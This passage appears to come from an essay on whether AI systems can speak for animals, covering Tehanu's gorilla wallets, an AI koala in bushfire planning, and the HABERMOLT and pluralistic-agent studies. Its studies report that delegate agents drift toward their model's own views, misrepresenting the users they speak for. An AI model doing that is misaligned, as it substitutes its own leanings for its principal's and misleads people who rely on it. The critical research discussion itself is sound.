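The process began with cameras. In Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation*, Tehanu's staff say their software recognises each gorilla by its nose print and links that identity to a wallet holding a set amount of money. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that the money came from existing conservation funds and that the developers claim the recognition software is 93% accurate.

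Tehanu then used the AI model to decide what the gorillas wanted. The model processed hundreds of scientific papers, along with field data and observations, and ranked needs such as safety, food and health. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the system used AWS and Anthropic technology. Local people did work that met the ranked needs, and Tehanu, acting as the gorillas' trustee, paid them by mobile phone and recorded the payments on a blockchain.

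AWS calls these the first digital transactions "by a non-human species". The announcement of Ledgard's talk *Money as Memory* (2025) more carefully describes the wallets as able to make payments "in line with AI-inferred gorilla interests". The gorillas themselves contributed only their faces. Nobody tested their preferences by offering them a choice between two things, as researchers did with mink, and park rangers already know without a ranking that gorillas do better without snares. So far the arrangement looks like a conservation grant held in a gorilla's name. It may be a good grant, because it pays people directly for work they can do at home.

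The trustee's own interests are harder to set aside. Brookings expects gorillas to request services through their trustee, including extra security against poachers, but also mobile phones and sensors to collect data about them. Ledgard's essay says the first thing any species will pay for is to be known, and he himself words the request as "record me and my kind". Tehanu's system relies on such records. Ledgard and Meijaard (2021), in *Digital Wallets for Endangered Wild Animals*, suggest that an orangutan might pay for tasks such as "observe me over time", "leave my tree alone" and "don't kill me". Few people would doubt that an orangutan wants to live, but the wish to be observed sounds more like a researcher's.

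Most accounts of the pilot come from people who took part in it. Project Syndicate's *Mutesi Rusagara* identifies one of the Brookings piece's two writers as a Rwandan minister of state for finance, and Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* says that Tehanu worked with the finance ministry. This is good evidence that the government cooperated, but neither article independently checks whether the payments helped any gorilla. Rwanda's gorillas were already increasing by 3% a year, so a larger family would prove little without a comparison group. The accounts also differ on the gorillas' value to the country, which one puts at nearly $1.4 billion and another at $1.55 billion.

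Adastra makes the strongest claim, that the model identified the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did, because it has no human bias. Adastra gives no figures to support this. The model learned from papers that scientists wrote, and comparing its accuracy with theirs would require knowing the gorillas' true priorities by some other means.

The Brookings article acknowledges that policymakers still need a process for selecting trustees and safeguards to keep them honest. Tehanu has meanwhile planned pilots with elephants in India and beech trees in Romania, and its supporters have discussed reaching 100 species by 2030. Its staff have not decided whether a wallet should belong to an individual, a species or a landscape. This is the dispute over whether the client is the salmon run or each fish, and someone has to settle it before opening an account. Ledgard's essay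 says that once a species has as many members as its habitat can hold, the income from its investments will probably go to local people, investors and the bank, an arrangement a court would examine closely if a child's trustee proposed it.

### A koala in a planning meeting

Unlike an agent, which may spend money unnoticed, a persona depends on people paying attention to it. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at a 2025 conference where fifteen human–computer interaction researchers discussed how planners preparing for bushfires might take account of nonhumans.

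The participants began without technology. Two of the three groups chose a gum tree and described it indirectly, through heat, fuel load and change over decades. The third chose a platypus and wanted to follow one animal through its day. Each group then spent ten to fifteen minutes talking to an AI koala on a website. The koala's designers had interviewed specialists and written instructions that set its identity, its tone and the limits of its knowledge. In a second prototype, the same koala appeared as a three-dimensional figure to a researcher wearing a headset, while the others watched on a large screen.

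Several participants found it hard to accept the voice as a koala's because it was female and chatty, with an American accent. An Australian accent might have been easier to accept, but koalas have no accent, and an Australian one would only have made the designers' choice harder to notice. The software was always listening, so people hesitated to speak while it answered and talked less to one another. At a real hearing, this could unintentionally silence an angler who knows the river.

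The participants thought the koala was "more educational than advocacy-oriented". They suggested that an advocate should challenge human assumptions, ask questions and adapt its tone to the audience. Those changes would probably make the koala more persuasive, but they would not give people a better reason to believe what it said about koalas.

Some participants also doubted that one koala could represent all the animals a fire affects, and one warned against turning animals into "Disney characters". They wondered whether a ranger might be a better intermediary in some settings. One questioned the accuracy of the information, asking "how do you know that it's correct?", and others wanted to mix real footage with the generated images, since planners' pictures tend to look too good. The participants were design researchers with no decision to make, so the workshop shows what people who build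 such tools worry about but not how a planning committee would behave. The team is running a further study with practitioners.

In a very small study, *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human Design* (Pyae, 2026), five people with backgrounds in engineering, geology and sustainability looked for traces of birds, insects and plants on a campus footbridge in Thailand. They then wrote descriptions of a bridge for all species, and AI software turned these into three-dimensional worlds they could walk through. Even when participants explicitly asked for equality between species, the worlds kept a human walkway in the middle and showed animals as decoration. Walking through the worlds made them seem more authoritative, but it also helped participants notice what was wrong. One participant said she had relied on the generated bridge to make decisions.

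A result from five people and one piece of software cannot establish a general bias. But it makes sense if generative models reproduce the usual assumptions in their training data, and people have written much more about salmon as food and sport than about what salmon need from a river.

### Agents whose principals can object

Some people already have AI agents that debate for them, and they can correct what those agents say. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. The agent can then join debates while she is away, write an opinion in her name, propose a joint statement, and rank other agents' statements. A voting rule picks the winning statement. The user can read and edit the notes, the opinion and the ranking at any time, and a weekly email shows her the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented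 her.

Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some probably never looked. Low and colleagues also found that opinions the agents wrote unattended were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, average similarity within a debate was 0.745 for unattended agents and 0.649 after an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

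Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own leanings on a topic were replacing the user's. They had only 33 opinions from interviews to compare, and similar opinions can each be faithful to the user's view. Still, the agents had living users who had shared their opinions with them.

If the charity set up an agent for the salmon, the notes would contain only what people put in them, and the weekly email would go to the charity. A Habermolt user who ignores her emails can still decide to read them later, which the salmon could never do.

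Debate may pull an agent further from its assigned view. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents with different political positions drifted towards their underlying model's default position as they argued. It also cites a 2025 study in which groups of agents developed biases that no agent showed on its own.

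In their own experiments, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Lasting disagreements appeared only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget. An agent that agrees so easily would be a poor negotiator for the salmon, because it might settle for a fish ladder in the first round of talks.

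In nearly 6,000 budget discussions, an agent brought the result closer to the preferences of the person it represented if that person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the model, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most while those on Mistral Large had the least. So if the construction company could afford a better model than the charity, or gave its agent more aggressive instructions, the salmon would do worse for reasons unrelated to the river. People already have this problem with lawyers, but a panel can recognise an expensive lawyer more easily than a better model.

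Anthis and colleagues then tested the process with 746 real people. The participants preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI system, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The researchers recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not replace it, but an animal such as a salmon can give an agent very little input to amplify.

### Whose claim is it?

In Saward's formula, a maker puts forward a subject that stands for others. When an AI speaks for salmon, it makes better sense to call the software the subject and whoever presents it the maker, even though the words come from the software. Similarly, when a charity's press office uses a photograph of a leaping fish, the press office is responsible for justifying it.

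Unlike a photograph, software produces sentences that nobody at the charity has read. If its output to the panel includes a statement that the salmon would accept a fish ladder, the charity can honestly say it never wrote that. But the charity chose to present the software as the salmon's voice, and it can withdraw the statement, give its reasons and lose donors over a mistake. The software can generate an apology, but doing so has no consequences for it.

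ExplorersWeb quotes a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable". The manual concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. One of the better features of the Rwandan pilot is that Tehanu is the named trustee, so critics know whom to hold responsible. Without a named trustee, if the ranking of gorilla needs left something out, Tehanu could blame Adastra, and Adastra could blame the companies whose technology it used. A persona makes its maker harder to see. For example, when Brookings says that a gorilla "requests" a service through its trustee, it means that Tehanu decided to buy the service.

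Under Rehfeld's theory, software can be a representative if the panel recognises it under the panel's rules. The qualified set might be any system that a river charity has registered, but whoever picks the model and writes its instructions does much of the selecting. Instead of finding a compliant charity, a chairman who wants the dam could try several models, or reword the instructions, until one produced the answer that a fish ladder would be enough. Nobody else would know about the discarded versions, so there would be no rejected group to go to the newspapers. An independent body could prevent this by choosing the system and publishing its instructions before the hearing, so that the company, the charity and the angler could all question the same one.

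Hypothetical acceptance is a harder test for software to pass. Byskov and Hyams look for speakers who have lived with the harm in question, and a language model has learned about floods only from descriptions. Their evidence about motives concerns empathy between people who have suffered similar things, so it gives no reason to expect such empathy from software. Future people might still accept an AI spokesperson with a good record of being right about them, but no system has one yet. Asking the system whether they would accept it doesn't help, because the system would be judging its own suitability.

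### What speaks for and against software

The best argument for an AI spokesperson is that it could represent unpopular animals. Donors give to salmon and forget eels, and no one came to the hearing for the leeches. In an afternoon, software could search more papers than any biologist could read in that time and prepare a case for the leeches. It also has no career or personal finances to protect, and no favourite species.

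The AI system is also easier to examine than a person. The angler could ask it the same question a hundred times, or change one detail, such as the name of the company, and see whether the answer changed. This would not work with the charity's officer, who would remember the previous question and become annoyed.

These advantages depend on how people set the system up. The software may have no stake in the dam, but its seller and buyer may both want a particular result. Outsiders can examine it only if its owner shares its instructions and sources, which a company may prefer to keep secret. Its information about leeches comes from what people have written, and they have written less about leeches than about salmon, so its statements will involve more guesswork for the species that have the fewest people to speak for them.

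An AI spokesperson's mistake can mislead more panels than a human officer's. If the officer is wrong about fish ladders, she misleads one panel, and an officer on another river may advise the next panel correctly. But if a hundred panels consult a model that makes the same mistake, it misleads all of them. The rival biologist may also have used that model to prepare, in which case her agreement looks like independent confirmation but isn't. And a cheap AI spokesperson gives a panel with a tight budget an excuse not to hire a biologist.

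Software seems a reasonable witness for the salmon if a named organisation answers for it and other witnesses can contradict it. The case for letting it spend money is weaker and depends almost entirely on the trustee. The case for giving it a vote is weaker still, because the objections to the officer's vote also apply here, and there is no officer to question.

### Predicting what animals will choose

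Researchers could test whether an AI system can provide any information about what animals want beyond what people have already written. Before a laboratory ran a choice experiment, they would describe the set-up to the system and ask it to predict which option the animals would use most, how quickly visits would fall as the door to an option got heavier, and how many animals would never go in. Biologists who know the species would answer the same questions, and so would people who don't. Someone with no stake in the result would keep the system's predictions sealed until the laboratory had run the experiment.

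If the system only matched the public, its statements about animals would deserve no more weight than a layperson's opinion. If it matched the biologists, it would be a useful substitute when a panel cannot find a biologist. If it repeatedly did better than the biologists, a claim like Adastra's would finally have some support.

The experiments have to be new, because a model that has learned about the mink and their pool can answer correctly from memory. The most useful ones are those where the animals surprise people, as the hens did with their choice of wire.

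A recent trial gave another result that is hard to guess. TechRadar's *Forget Dr Doolittle* reports that a team from the University of Glasgow let red-ruffed lemurs at a safari park change sounds, images and scents with a device that visitors could also operate. The lemurs used it 541 times over 20 days. They used it least when they alone controlled it, and more when people shared control. They may have liked sharing, or they may have come over to look at the people. Models trained from now on may have learned this result, but researchers could instead ask them to predict how a different species would behave, or what lemurs would do if the visitors were hidden.

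Tehanu could try something similar without disturbing the gorillas. It has cameras and a model that is supposed to identify what the gorillas need, so it could have the model predict which of two areas the family will feed in next month. The park's trackers could make their own guesses.

A good score would show only that a system can predict the choices of animals like those in the test, not what is good for them. A system that predicts what mink do may be no use for pearl mussels, which can't show their preferences by pushing doors.

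Nobody can run choice experiments on people who don't exist yet, but a developer could test an AI spokesperson on the past. It could train a model only on text written before 1930 and prompt it to speak for the people of the 2020s on how their rivers should be managed. If the model predicted that they would be grateful for dams that Americans have since paid to remove, the panel would have good reason to be cautious about a system trained on today's text that speaks for the people of the next century.
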